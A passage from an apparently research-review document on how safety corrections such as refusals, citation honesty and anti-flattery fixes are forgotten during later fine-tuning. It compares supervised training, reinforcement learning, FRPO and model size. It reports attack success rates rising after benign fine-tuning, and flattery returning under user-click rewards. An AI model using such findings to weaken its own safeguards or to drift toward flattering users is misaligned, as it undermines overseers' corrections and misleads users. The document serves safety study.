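Supervised replay turned the direction furthest on both models and gave the lowest attack success rate. On Mistral, training without replay turned it almost as far but gave the highest rate. Distillation hardly turned it and gave roughly the original model's rate. A stable direction seems to indicate that behaviour has not changed, which is desirable only if the model refused well to begin with. These results are therefore compatible with those of *RefusalGuard*, since keeping the original geometry should help such a model.

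Refusals can also come to depend on something else inside the model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado estimated how much each model's refusals still depended on its own direction. For Llama, about 71% of refusals depended on it after distillation and about 6% after supervised replay, although the replay-trained model refused nearly every harmful request. They caution that they examined only one layer in each model, and that another layer or direction might account for the rest. The company would have the same problem if it monitored its citation fix through internal measurements. A harmless internal change could trigger an alert, while a fault the model had always had could go undetected.

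### Whether other corrections are as fragile

Refusals look more fragile than the skills that models learn in the same rounds. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's runs without replay, scores on earlier tasks dropped by at most 2.3 points on average, while attack success rose by 17 points on one model and 28 on the other. But each of those tasks had a recognisable kind of prompt, and no later round taught a different response to it, whereas a harmful request looks much like any other request, and nearly every example in an ordinary dataset shows the model doing what the user asked.

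*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that refusal is a switch near the output that selects which kind of answer a request gets, which would explain why models both lose and recover it easily. If so, refusals may represent a class of corrections that teach a model when to hold back an ability it keeps. Later data could undo such a correction by repeatedly showing the model using the ability, even without contradicting the correction directly. The loss of harmlessness in the DPO runs on Llama 3, after rounds on helpfulness and truthfulness, also fits this pattern.

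Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning on ordinary tasks can weaken a model's ability to recognise harmful content as well as its refusals. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the attack success rate against guard models, which are separate models that flag harmful content, from 9.2% to 17.1%. Ung and colleagues' model lost up to 38 points of accuracy at labelling toxic statements.

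The company's citation fix has the features that seem to make refusals fragile. It requires the model to decline part of a request, it often affects the opening words of a reply, and ordinary training data almost never includes cases where it applies. The flattery fix is probably less vulnerable, because a frank review differs from a glowing one throughout, but a later dataset full of cheerful, encouraging replies could still weaken it. None of these studies trained both refusals and another kind of correction into one model and then put both through the same later rounds, a comparison that would show how far the refusal figures apply to other corrections.

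## How the training method changes what is kept

Some corrections are more easily forgotten than others, and the company can't choose which kind its model needs. However, the method it chooses for training the later rounds also affects how much of the citation fix remains.

### How much the model learns in the round

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, tracked forgetting during single rounds of LoRA training on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Each round had 260 steps with 32 examples per step. The data were either instructions with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or news articles published after the model was trained.

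To measure forgetting, Kalajdzievski calculated the next-token loss on encyclopedic text, but used the original model's prediction as the target instead of the token in the text. The measure therefore rises whenever the fine-tuned model drifts away from the original, even where the original was wrong. It rose in a nearly straight line as the loss on the new data fell:

L_f ≈ s − c L_ft

L_f is the forgetting and L_ft is the loss on the new data. The fitted values were c = 1.73 and s = 2.05 for the instructions, and c = 1.06 and s = 3.13 for the news. Lowering the loss on the new data by 0.1 therefore came with 0.17 more forgetting for the instructions and 0.11 more for the news. The line accounted for about 95% of the variation in forgetting for the instructions and about 97% for the news.

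Kalajdzievski also fitted forgetting to the number of update steps, N, and the number of weights that the round trains, P:

L_f ≈ S − K [(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ

S, K, a and b are constants. For the instructions, α was 0.035, β was 0.147 and ρ was 7.69. For the news, they were 0.046, 0.104 and 7.60. More steps or a larger adapter shrink the bracketed term, so forgetting rises towards the ceiling S at a slowing rate. Kalajdzievski concludes that a developer who wants a particular loss on the new data cannot avoid the forgetting by stopping early or training fewer weights, because both also reduce what the model learns.

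P counts only the weights in the LoRA adapter. The underlying model was the same in every run. For a weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an adapter of rank 8 has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096), or 65,536, trainable weights, and one of rank 256 has 32 times as many. The formula describes what happens between those two adapter sizes, and it doesn't show whether a model with ten times as many parameters would forget less.

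It also doesn't show which correction a round has damaged. Kalajdzievski checked refusals by hand on 50 harmful requests, using the smallest adapter, which had forgotten least. The original model refused 32, the model trained on news refused 24, and the one trained on instructions refused 16. But on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, training on news did more damage than training on instructions.

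### Supplied answers and the model's own

The loss in these formulas measures how closely the model copies particular texts. The company only needs the model to stop refusing medical questions, and thousands of differently worded answers would meet that goal.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy supplied answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers. They used four Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For supervised fine-tuning, they had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write the answers and kept only the correct ones. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, a common method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An automatic check scored each answer 1 or 0.

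Each model was trained on one task and tested on the others, as well as on mathematics and two sets of safety questions. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on everything else, in percentage points, for the two largest models. A negative loss is a small improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised, gain | Supervised, loss elsewhere | GRPO, gain | GRPO, loss elsewhere |
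|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, exam questions | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, exam questions | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The loss elsewhere is an average, so a figure near zero does not prove that the model kept its refusals. But the gap between the methods is far too wide for this to change the overall conclusion.

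Smaller steps reduced the forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, but the models then learned less of the new task, even with more passes through the data. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers also did not solve the problem when the model wrote them all before training began. When Chen and colleagues had the model write fresh answers at the start of each pass, it learned the new task as well as with the supplied answers and forgot little or nothing. As the model changes, answers from the start of the round probably no longer match what it would write.

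### Why its own answers move a model less

Suppose a user asks the company's model for a source, and the model has four possible replies. One cites an invented paper. The other three honestly decline, and a human editor wrote one of those in words the model would almost never use.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the push on each reply's logit in a simple model of this kind. Supervised fine-tuning on the editor's reply pushes that reply's logit by 1 − p and the other logits by −p, where p is each reply's current probability. Reinforcement learning pushes each logit by p(r − r̄), where r is the reply's reward and r̄ is the average reward. If honest replies earn 1 and replies that invent papers earn 0, r̄ is 0.4 here.

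| Reply | Probability now | Push from copying the editor | Push from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites an invented paper | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.24 |
| "I don't have a source for that" | 0.30 | −0.30 | +0.18 |
| "I can't point you to one" | 0.09 | −0.09 | +0.054 |
| The editor's wording | 0.01 | +0.99 | +0.006 |

Training the model to copy the editor's wording raises the probability of that wording most strongly, because the model initially gives it such a low probability. It also lowers the probability of two honest replies that needed no correction. Training with a reward mostly raises the probability of the honest reply that the model was already most likely to give.

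Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure how far training moves a model by the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p)

The sum runs over all the replies, with q the new probability and p the old one. If the model ends up always using the editor's words, the divergence is log(1/0.01), or 4.6. Of the models that never invent a paper, the one nearest to the old model keeps the three honest replies in their old proportions, at 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025, and its divergence is log(1/0.4), or 0.92. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the nearest solution that the model can represent. Real training only tends towards that solution. The pushes in the table would favour the most common honest reply more than the nearest solution does.

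A smaller change on the new prompts should also do less damage elsewhere, because large logit changes on one example carry over to others, as in Jin and Ren's kernel formula. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the divergence on the new task predicted forgetting of old ones. The best predictor was KL(p‖q), which swaps the old and new probabilities in the formula. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network, against 93% for KL(q‖p), and for 71% in language models. In the small network, no measure of weight change accounted for more than 58%. When they used supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs, the network forgot less than with reinforcement learning. The choice of training answers therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm.

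Liang and colleagues show how training on correct answers in an unfamiliar style can cause mistakes. Suppose all the answers in a new dataset are correct, but one type nearly always uses the same phrase while another type varies. The model learns to favour the stock phrase on anything that resembles the new prompts, and may then choose it for an old question where it is wrong. They prove that these errors occur under supervised fine-tuning, but not under reinforcement learning if the model starts with no preference between phrasings. The proof covers a linear classifier with two kinds of answer, so it establishes that style alone can cause forgetting, but not how often this happens in a chat model.

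The advantage of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. Chen and colleagues represented old knowledge and a new task as two separate peaks in a simulated probability curve. When the model could form only one peak, reinforcement learning lost slightly more of the old knowledge than supervised training did. When the model had a second peak that could move towards the new task, reinforcement learning left the peak for the old knowledge largely intact. They argue that language models are closer to the second case.

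### Where the advantage shrinks

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven image question-answering tasks in turn. On average, a task's accuracy ended 10.4 points below its best with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 points below with GRPO.

Before any training, the model scored 90.5% on science questions, the first task. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score to 95.2%, but it fell to 76.1% after the other six tasks, far below its starting score. GRPO raised it to 95.6%, and it fell only to 93.0% after the other six, though this drop was still about half of the 5.1-point gain.

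GRPO also taught the model much less than supervised fine-tuning did where the model started out weak. On pathology images, accuracy rose from 21.8% to 41.3% with GRPO and to 62.2% with supervised fine-tuning. This fits how GRPO works, since a reward can strengthen only answers that a model already produces sometimes. If the company's model never produces answers that acknowledge a missing source, it will need some written examples before a reward can help.

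Lai and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning reduced general ability even when it was not done in rounds. On MMLU-Pro, a hard general exam, the score fell from 47.5% to 30.6% after sequential supervised training on seven tasks, and to 33.2% after joint supervised training on all seven. The score was 48.3% after training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, but 35.4% after ReMax, another such method, so reinforcement learning does not always preserve general abilities. The supervised runs used a learning rate ten times as high as the reinforcement learning runs, which may explain part of the gap between them.

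Researchers disagree about why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Lai and colleagues point out that GRPO makes no update on a prompt when all the sampled answers get the same score, so it leaves settled behaviour alone. Chen and colleagues tested REINFORCE, an older method that does not compare answers within a group. In most cases it caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, though the model also learned less. Shenfeld and colleagues got similar results from a version that trains only on the model's own correct answers. A method that trained on right and wrong answers from other sources caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Together, these tests favour the explanation that training on the model's own answers reduces forgetting.

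Chen and colleagues also report that KL divergence and forgetting were not always linked in their experiments. The company could compare its models from before and after the third round on medical questions as an early warning, since that requires no old data. It would still have to rerun the citation tests.

Later work mostly supports training on the model's own answers, and extends it to other methods:

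- *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) replayed the model's own outputs on earlier tasks. Average backward transfer for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from −13.9 points without replay to −0.7 with a 10% share of replay. Across three models, the remaining loss was 42% to 46% smaller than with ordinary replay.
- *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a better balance between learning a coding task and keeping other abilities than GRPO achieved.
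- *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when robot-control models learned tasks in sequence through reinforcement learning. This was only one of several ingredients, however, and removing any of them brought catastrophic forgetting back.

*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another robotics paper, treats forgetting as a central problem of reinforcement learning itself, particularly when the reward covers only a narrow part of what the model can do. It cites earlier work in which training collapsed once the researchers removed a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. Lai and colleagues saw a milder effect without that penalty. GRPO still preserved the seven tasks, but training became unstable, and the score on a test of whether the model reports objects not in a picture fell from 86.6% to 74.2%. Older methods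 instead penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, which Shenfeld and colleagues regard as an approximate way of limiting the same divergence.

### Training the first correction to last

A correction that a model learned through reinforcement learning may not last. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model further with GRPO, which raised its score on 500 problems from 56.6% to 73.0%. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to write code, and its mathematics score fell to 42.3%, well below its score before the GRPO training.

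Their own method, FRPO, changes the first round. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of the current model. FRPO maximises the lowest average reward among all the models within a certain KL divergence of it, which stand for whatever later fine-tuning might produce. The developers do not have to train those other models, because the problem reduces to maximising

−λ log E[e^(−r/λ)]

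where r is the reward for an answer, E is the average over the model's own answers, and λ sets how much the worst answers count. With a very large λ this becomes the ordinary average.

Suppose one version of the company's model always earns 0.8, while another earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 the tenth time, when it invents a paper. The second has the higher average, 0.9. With λ at 0.2, the formula gives the second version 0.45 and the first 0.8, so training would prefer the first. With λ at 2, the second version scores 0.87, so training would prefer it instead.

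Rare bad answers matter because later training can make them common. Raising the share of invented papers from 10% to 50% takes a KL divergence of 0.51. Raising it from 0.1% to 50% takes 2.76, so a later round would have to change the model much more.

On the mathematics task, the best version of FRPO also reached 73.0%, and it scored 64.5% after the same code training. It kept about half of the first round's gain, while the GRPO model kept none. The two models learned to code about equally well, scoring 62.4% and 62.5%. FRPO's scores did not vary smoothly with λ, and were 63.1% at λ = 1, 53.6% at 0.5 and 59.3% at 0.2.

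Sabbaghi and colleagues also used FRPO to teach Mistral and Qwen chat models to refuse harmful requests, training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. After supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca or school mathematics, these models refused more harmful requests than models taught to refuse with GRPO. Mistral's final school mathematics score was similar for the two methods (56.2% with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO), so the FRPO models did not keep more refusals simply by learning less.

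The best λ was 0.2 for refusals and 2 for mathematics, because the rewards varied about ten times as much in mathematics. The researchers show that λ should be roughly the standard deviation of the rewards divided by √(2ρ), where ρ is the KL divergence that the developer expects later rounds to cause. A developer can therefore estimate λ without trying many values, but has to guess how much later rounds will change the model.

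A correction trained to survive later fine-tuning may also be harder to weaken deliberately. When Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned the models for helpfulness with GRPO, lower values of λ preserved more safety but gave slightly less helpful models. If the company used FRPO and its citation round made the model too cautious, the needless medical refusals would probably be harder to remove in the third round.

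### Alignment training under later reinforcement learning

If models forget less when they learn from their own answers, later reinforcement learning on code or mathematics should leave most earlier alignment training in place. Few studies have tested this, and their results are mixed.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models that were trained to have a fixed character, including preferences for cheese and for America, and then went through reinforcement learning. After a control run on harmless prompts, with no reward opposing either preference, the models still showed the cheese preference in 90.0% to 99.7% of tests. The pro-American preference ended between 18.8% and 89.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on coding left it at 59.5% in models that had learned assigned rules and 77.0% in models whose rules were grounded in values. Severe general misbehaviour stayed at or below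 0.5% throughout. A later round of training can therefore weaken one trained preference and leave another largely intact, even when its reward is unrelated to both.

Earlier safety training can also limit what later reinforcement learning does. If a model almost never writes harmful answers, a badly designed reward has few of them to reinforce. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) calls this a safety buffer. The paper compares the same reinforcement learning on pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions, and attributes the protection to safety training rather than model size. It also finds that the design of the training environment determines whether safety training helps or hurts.

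Reinforcement learning gives little protection against the return of habits that an earlier correction made rarer but did not remove. If a model still flatters users in one reply out of a hundred, it will sometimes do so during reinforcement learning, and a reward that favours flattery will make it more common. This may have happened with the 2025 GPT-4o update, which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up clicks.

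Forgetting still seems to matter when large developers use reinforcement learning, since the teams behind GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 added a final stage to recover earlier abilities. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tests only supervised fine-tuning, and it lists whether alignment properties survive later capability training as an important open question.

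Developers can also continue alignment training during the later stage instead of relying on the earlier training to last. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers replaced 5% of the reinforcement learning data with alignment-focused data. On every capability test, the resulting model matched or beat a model trained with the same amount of computing but without the alignment data. On a set of graduate-level science questions, for example, it scored 76.2% against 71.5%. The company could similarly keep a small share of citation requests in every later round and use a program to check whether each cited paper exists.

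## Whether larger models forget less

Most experiments on lost corrections used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the models behind popular chat services are probably much larger. If larger models forget less, those experiments overstate how much such a service would lose. Suppose the company replaces its 8-billion-parameter model with one of 70 billion and repeats its three rounds on the same data. More of the citation fix might survive, but published results conflict on whether size helps, and most of them come from comparisons in which something else changed along with the number of parameters.

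### Where larger models lost less

The clearest evidence that larger models forget less comes from image classifiers. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, took networks pretrained on about 14 million pictures and trained each one first to tell apart aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and then to tell apart dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. While learning the second group, a network with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first, while one of the same type with 86.7 million parameters lost less than 0.5%.

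A network can seem to remember well because it hardly learned the second task. To account for this, Ramasesh and colleagues repeated the training on the second task with many learning rates and training lengths, then compared the best accuracy each network could reach on the new task for a given accuracy on the old one. Larger networks did better on this comparison too. In a sequence of ten tasks, the largest network lost an average of 1.8% accuracy per task, and 2.9% at worst.

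The gain from size depended on the images. On six other pairs of tasks, the results improved roughly as a power of network size. For the same type of network, the exponent was −0.99 on flowers and −0.31 on house numbers. If these exponents describe the average error on the two tasks, a network with ten times the parameters would have about a tenth of the error on flowers and half the error on house numbers. Even the largest of these networks has about 1% as many parameters as the company's present model.

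In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues tested language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They paused a model's training, trained it once on a batch of new text, and then went back to the usual training text. They counted a token in the batch as memorised if the model's top guess for it was right. The share of memorised tokens dropped quickly and then levelled off, at a higher level for larger models.

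This test is closer to a correction than the image tests, because a small amount of new material was followed by a lot of other training. But the batch came from the same collection as the rest of the training text, so the later training probably reinforced much of what the batch had taught. Tirumala and colleagues say that their set-up differs from catastrophic forgetting. A larger model also predicts more tokens correctly in unseen text, so some of the difference may reflect better prediction instead of better memory. The choice of measure also matters, because in many of the tests the share of tokens predicted correctly had levelled off while the model's loss on the batch was still rising.

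Liu and Niehues (2025) fine-tuned models to translate between some languages and then tested them on language pairs they had not trained on, as reported in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters forgot much less than one with 0.5 billion on every language pair. An older type of translation model also forgot less with 615 million parameters than with 175 million.

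Two details weaken the Qwen comparison. When Liu and Niehues trained all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model, they used a fifth of the learning rate because training was unstable at the higher one, and a lower rate would reduce forgetting at any size. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters also did badly after fine-tuning on only 117,000 sentence pairs, all of which paired English with another language. When asked to translate directly between two of the other languages, it used the right language 22.1% of the time, down from 85.1%. The Qwen model of about the same size forgot little on the same data.

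### Where they lost as much or more

In *Continual Learning Under Language Shift* (2023), Gogoulou, Lesort and colleagues trained language models with 126 million, 356 million and 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on English and then on Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian in different orders. They measured forgetting by the rise in next-token loss on English.

Loss calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. When the average loss rises by 1 nat, the probability the model gives to the correct next token typically falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. A rise of 0.1 nats cuts it by about 10%.

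Training on Icelandic raised the English loss from 3.45 to 4.43 in the smallest model and from 2.79 to 3.89 in the largest. The largest model was still better at English afterwards, but its loss had risen slightly more, by 1.10 nats against 0.98. Training on Danish instead lowered the English loss, by 0.28 nats in the smallest model and 0.22 in the largest. Gogoulou and colleagues think this happened because Danish syntax is similar to English syntax and a little over 1% of the Danish text was in English. Whether the model forgot English depended on the later training data, and size made little difference.

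They also trained models on Icelandic alone, which gives a baseline for estimating how much English the other models retained. The Icelandic-only models had an English loss of 4.60 at the smallest size and 4.15 at the largest. Before their Icelandic stage, the models trained on English first had losses 1.15 nats lower than this at the smallest size and 1.36 lower at the largest. Afterwards the gaps were 0.17 and 0.26 nats, so the smallest model kept 15% of its advantage and the largest 19%.

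Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, reported that larger models forgot more. They trained four sizes of BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model, on five tasks in turn: simplifying text, writing empathetic dialogue, generating questions, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines. After each task they tested general abilities that these tasks did not teach. They measured forgetting as the percentage drop from the starting score, averaged over the five rounds of testing.

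| BLOOMZ parameters | Exam questions, before | After all five tasks | Reported forgetting | Reading comprehension, before | After all five tasks | Reported forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% | 23.8% | 9.5% | 36.8% | 27.3% | 18.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 24.5% | 10.7% | 42.7% | 30.1% | 24.3% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% | 24.3% | 14.6% | 48.3% | 31.4% | 27.6% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% | 25.6% | 18.4% | 48.8% | 33.1% | 26.8% |

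On the exam questions, the largest model lost almost twice as large a share of its score as the smallest.

### How much there was to lose

Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models forgot more because they started with higher scores, and their table supports this more strongly than they say. The exam questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The smallest model started only 2 points above that, and the largest 8 points above. All four finished within about a point of 25%, so each had lost nearly all of its advantage over guessing. The reported percentage of forgetting rises with size mainly because the larger models scored higher at the start.

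The reading questions also have four options, so guessing would score 25%. If we subtract that from every score, the smallest model kept 19% of its original advantage over guessing, the two middle sizes kept 29% and 27%, and the largest kept 34%. On this calculation size helped a little, the reverse of what the published measure suggests.

Learning more does not explain why the larger models forgot more, either. The version with 7.1 billion parameters started ahead of the 3-billion version on all five new tasks and finished within two points of it on each, so it gained less from the training.

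Differences between models of the same size were as large as the differences between sizes. LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, lost 34.6% of its exam score by the measure in the table, and BLOOM, with 7.1 billion, lost 13.5%. LLaMA had started higher, and both ended at about the level of guessing. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA already trained on 52,000 general instructions, lost 18.1% and was the only model of this size to finish clearly above guessing, at 29.9%. But BLOOMZ, the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, lost more than BLOOM did on all three groups of tests.

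The company would have the same problem if it compared two sizes of model by the raw drop in citation scores. If the larger model reached 98% after the first round and the smaller one 80%, the larger could show a bigger drop even if both fell all the way back to their scores before the correction. Measuring retention would avoid this.

### Pretraining before the first task

Ramasesh and colleagues found that larger size reduced forgetting only in pretrained networks. Networks trained from scratch forgot much more, and making them larger did not clearly help. To check whether differences in starting accuracy explained the gap, they shortened the pretrained networks' training on the first task so that both kinds of network began the second task with the same accuracy. The pretrained networks still forgot less.

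Their result fits the older experiments. Extra hidden units did not help networks that started from random weights, while McRae and Hetherington's pretrained network hardly suffered from interference. Forgetting also fell as pretraining went on, and a network pretrained on one-sixteenth of the pictures lost about 3% on the first task.

Ramasesh and colleagues looked for the reason in the networks' internal representations. For two categories of picture, A and B, they compared the activations near the output, f, of every picture in one category with those of every picture in the other:

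S = Σ (f_a · f_b)² / √[ Σ (f_a · f_a′)² × Σ (f_b · f_b′)² ]

The numerator adds up the squared inner products between pictures from different categories. The denominator does the same within each category, so the result does not depend on the size of the activations. With one picture in each category, S is the squared cosine of the angle between their activations. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0.25 if they are 60 degrees apart and 0 if they are at right angles.

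The overlap S was lower for pretrained networks than for networks trained from scratch, and among pretrained networks it fell with size, so larger pretrained networks seem to store different categories in more separate directions. French had tried to achieve this separation in 1991 by sharpening activations. Ramasesh and colleagues call their experiments initial steps. The correlation between low overlap and low forgetting does not show that one causes the other.

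Size did not protect Gogoulou and colleagues' models, although they also had a long first stage of training, on English. In that experiment English was the material at risk, and the Icelandic stage that followed was just as long. In the image experiments, pretraining came before the first task and was not itself tested. The company's citation fix is like that first task, since it comes after pretraining and before the later rounds. Luo and colleagues tested abilities that the models had mostly acquired before the sequence began, so their results are better evidence about losing pretrained knowledge than about losing something learned by fine-tuning.

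### Tokens per parameter

The Pythia models come in several sizes and were all pretrained on the same text, so comparing them separates the effect of size from that of pretraining data. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained five of them, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, on 40 million tokens of Korean text without replay. They then measured how much each model's loss rose on English and on computer code.

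| Parameters | Learning rate | Korean tokens per parameter | Rise in loss on old text, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.00003 | 0.247 | 1.448 |
| 410 million | 0.0001 | 0.099 | 0.664 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.0001 | 0.028 | 0.473 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.00003 | 0.0058 | 0.109 |
| 12 billion | 0.00003 | 0.0034 | 0.101 |

The smallest model's probability for the right token fell to about a quarter of its former value, while the largest model's fell to about nine-tenths. Han and colleagues also quote a larger loss for the smallest model, 3.1 nats, but that comes from a run at ten times the learning rate in the table, in which the model broke down.

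The third column shows the difficulty with this comparison. Every model saw the same 40 million tokens, so the largest saw about 70 times fewer per parameter than the smallest. Han and colleagues argue that the largest models forget little because they are "underfed, not because they are large", and that more training would bring out the forgetting. They tested this by training the two largest models on 160 million tokens and recording the loss along the way:

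| Korean tokens so far | 6.9 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 0.238 | 0.044 |
| 80 million | 0.311 | 0.070 |
| 120 million | 0.311 | 0.076 |
| 160 million | 0.305 | 0.076 |

The loss did grow, by 28% in one model and 70% in the other, but nearly all of the growth came before 80 million tokens. The 12-billion-parameter model ended far below where the small models had been after 40 million, though its learning rate was also lower than theirs. The levelling-off may partly reflect the learning rate, which falls over the course of a run. Even so, the results do not show that a large model catches up with a small one if it trains for longer. (At 40 million tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter model had lost more than in the previous table because this run still had a long way to go and its learning rate had not yet fallen. The 12-billion-parameter model had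 lost less, probably because Han and colleagues trained it at a rate of 0.00001 this time instead of 0.00003.)

Tokens per parameter do not seem to fully explain how much a model forgets. After 160 million tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter model had trained on about 0.023 tokens per parameter, close to the 0.028 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model in its shorter run. The larger model lost 0.305 nats, and the smaller one lost 0.473. The difference might be a true benefit of size, but the larger model also trained at less than a third of the smaller model's learning rate.

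A model of fixed size forgets more the longer it is trained on new data. When Han and colleagues trained the 410-million-parameter model on code, its loss on old text rose by 0.325 nats after 40 million tokens and by 1.270 after 400 million, at the same learning rate. Liu and Niehues also found that forgetting grew steadily as they raised the number of training sentences for each language pair from 12,000 to 1.2 million. Both results agree with Kalajdzievski's formula, in which forgetting grows with the number of update steps.

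It may not matter to the company whether a larger model forgets less because of its size or because of its lower exposure. Suppose its citation data consist of 5,000 examples of 300 tokens each, and it trains on them three times. That is 4.5 million tokens, or about 0.0006 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.00006 for the 70-billion-parameter one. If the company uses the same data for either model, it does get the benefit of lower exposure by choosing the larger one. If a team with a larger model also collects more data, that benefit shrinks or disappears.

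### The learning rate

For every model except the smallest, Han and colleagues used the learning rate at which it learned Korean best. This is fair in one sense, because a developer would do the same, but it means that the learning rate changes along with model size. The largest drop in their results, from 0.473 nats at 1.4 billion parameters to 0.109 at 6.9 billion, occurs where the learning rate also falls, from 0.0001 to 0.00003.

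The same change in learning rate had a similar effect on a model whose size did not change. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters lost 0.629 nats at the higher rate and 0.137 at the lower one, a 4.6-fold reduction. The reduction between the two Pythia models was 4.3-fold, so the lower rate could account for all of it. The Qwen model learned only about 15% less Korean at the lower rate.

A comparison at equal learning rates is possible for the smallest and largest Pythia models:

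| Learning rate | 160 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.49 nats | less than 0.025 nats |
| 0.00003 | 1.45 nats | 0.10 nats |
| 0.0003 | 3.1 nats | 6.0 nats |
| 0.001 | 5.2 nats | 6.6 nats |

At the two lower learning rates, the large model forgot far less than the small one, which is probably the study's best evidence that something other than the learning rate protects it. At the two higher rates it forgot more, but those runs had failed altogether, since the large model also ended up worse at Korean than before training, and no developer would keep the result. Still, the table shows that researchers who use one rate for every size could find that large models forget less or more, depending on the rate they pick.

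Luo and colleagues used a single learning rate of 0.00002 for all their BLOOMZ models. It was probably low enough not to break the largest one, but they did not try other rates. Liu and Niehues lowered the rate for their larger models when they trained all the weights, and Tirumala and colleagues also varied it across sizes, which makes the effect of size hard to separate from the effect of the rate. Ramasesh and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each network's best results over a range of rates.

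### What the new data contain

Korean text is an unusual kind of new data for a model that knows mainly English and code, and Han and colleagues found that much of the forgetting came from this. The last weight matrix of a language model has one row for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's output embedding. The model's score for a token is the inner product of that row, w, with its internal representation of the text so far, h. For a token that is not the right answer, the gradient of the loss with respect to its row is

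p h

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token. For the right answer it is (p − 1) h, which pushes the score up.

Most English words never appear as the right answer in Korean text, so the gradients on their rows only lower their scores. Each gradient is tiny because p is tiny, but they all point in roughly the same direction. The Adam optimiser divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so these small, steady gradients produce steps of nearly full size. When Han and colleagues froze the weights with the smallest gradients in this matrix, forgetting fell by 31% to 51% in five models, and the models learned Korean just as well.

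The company's corrections would be in the language its users already write in, so few tokens would be missing. This makes the results with other kinds of data more relevant:

| New data | 410 million parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.043 nats | 0.056 nats |
| Code | 0.080 nats | 0.083 nats |
| Korean | 0.657 nats | 0.512 nats |

Both models used the same learning rate for each kind of data. The larger one forgot less only when the new data were in Korean. They forgot almost equally with code, and the larger model forgot somewhat more with mathematics. The losses are small and the models differ in size by a factor of only 3.5, so these results do not rule out a benefit at much larger sizes.

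Scores on actual tasks show a similar pattern. After training on mathematics with a little replay, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model lost an average of 4.3 points on five standard tests, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model lost 3.2. The smaller model trained on 60 million tokens and the larger on 40 million, so at least part of the gap comes from the smaller model's extra training.

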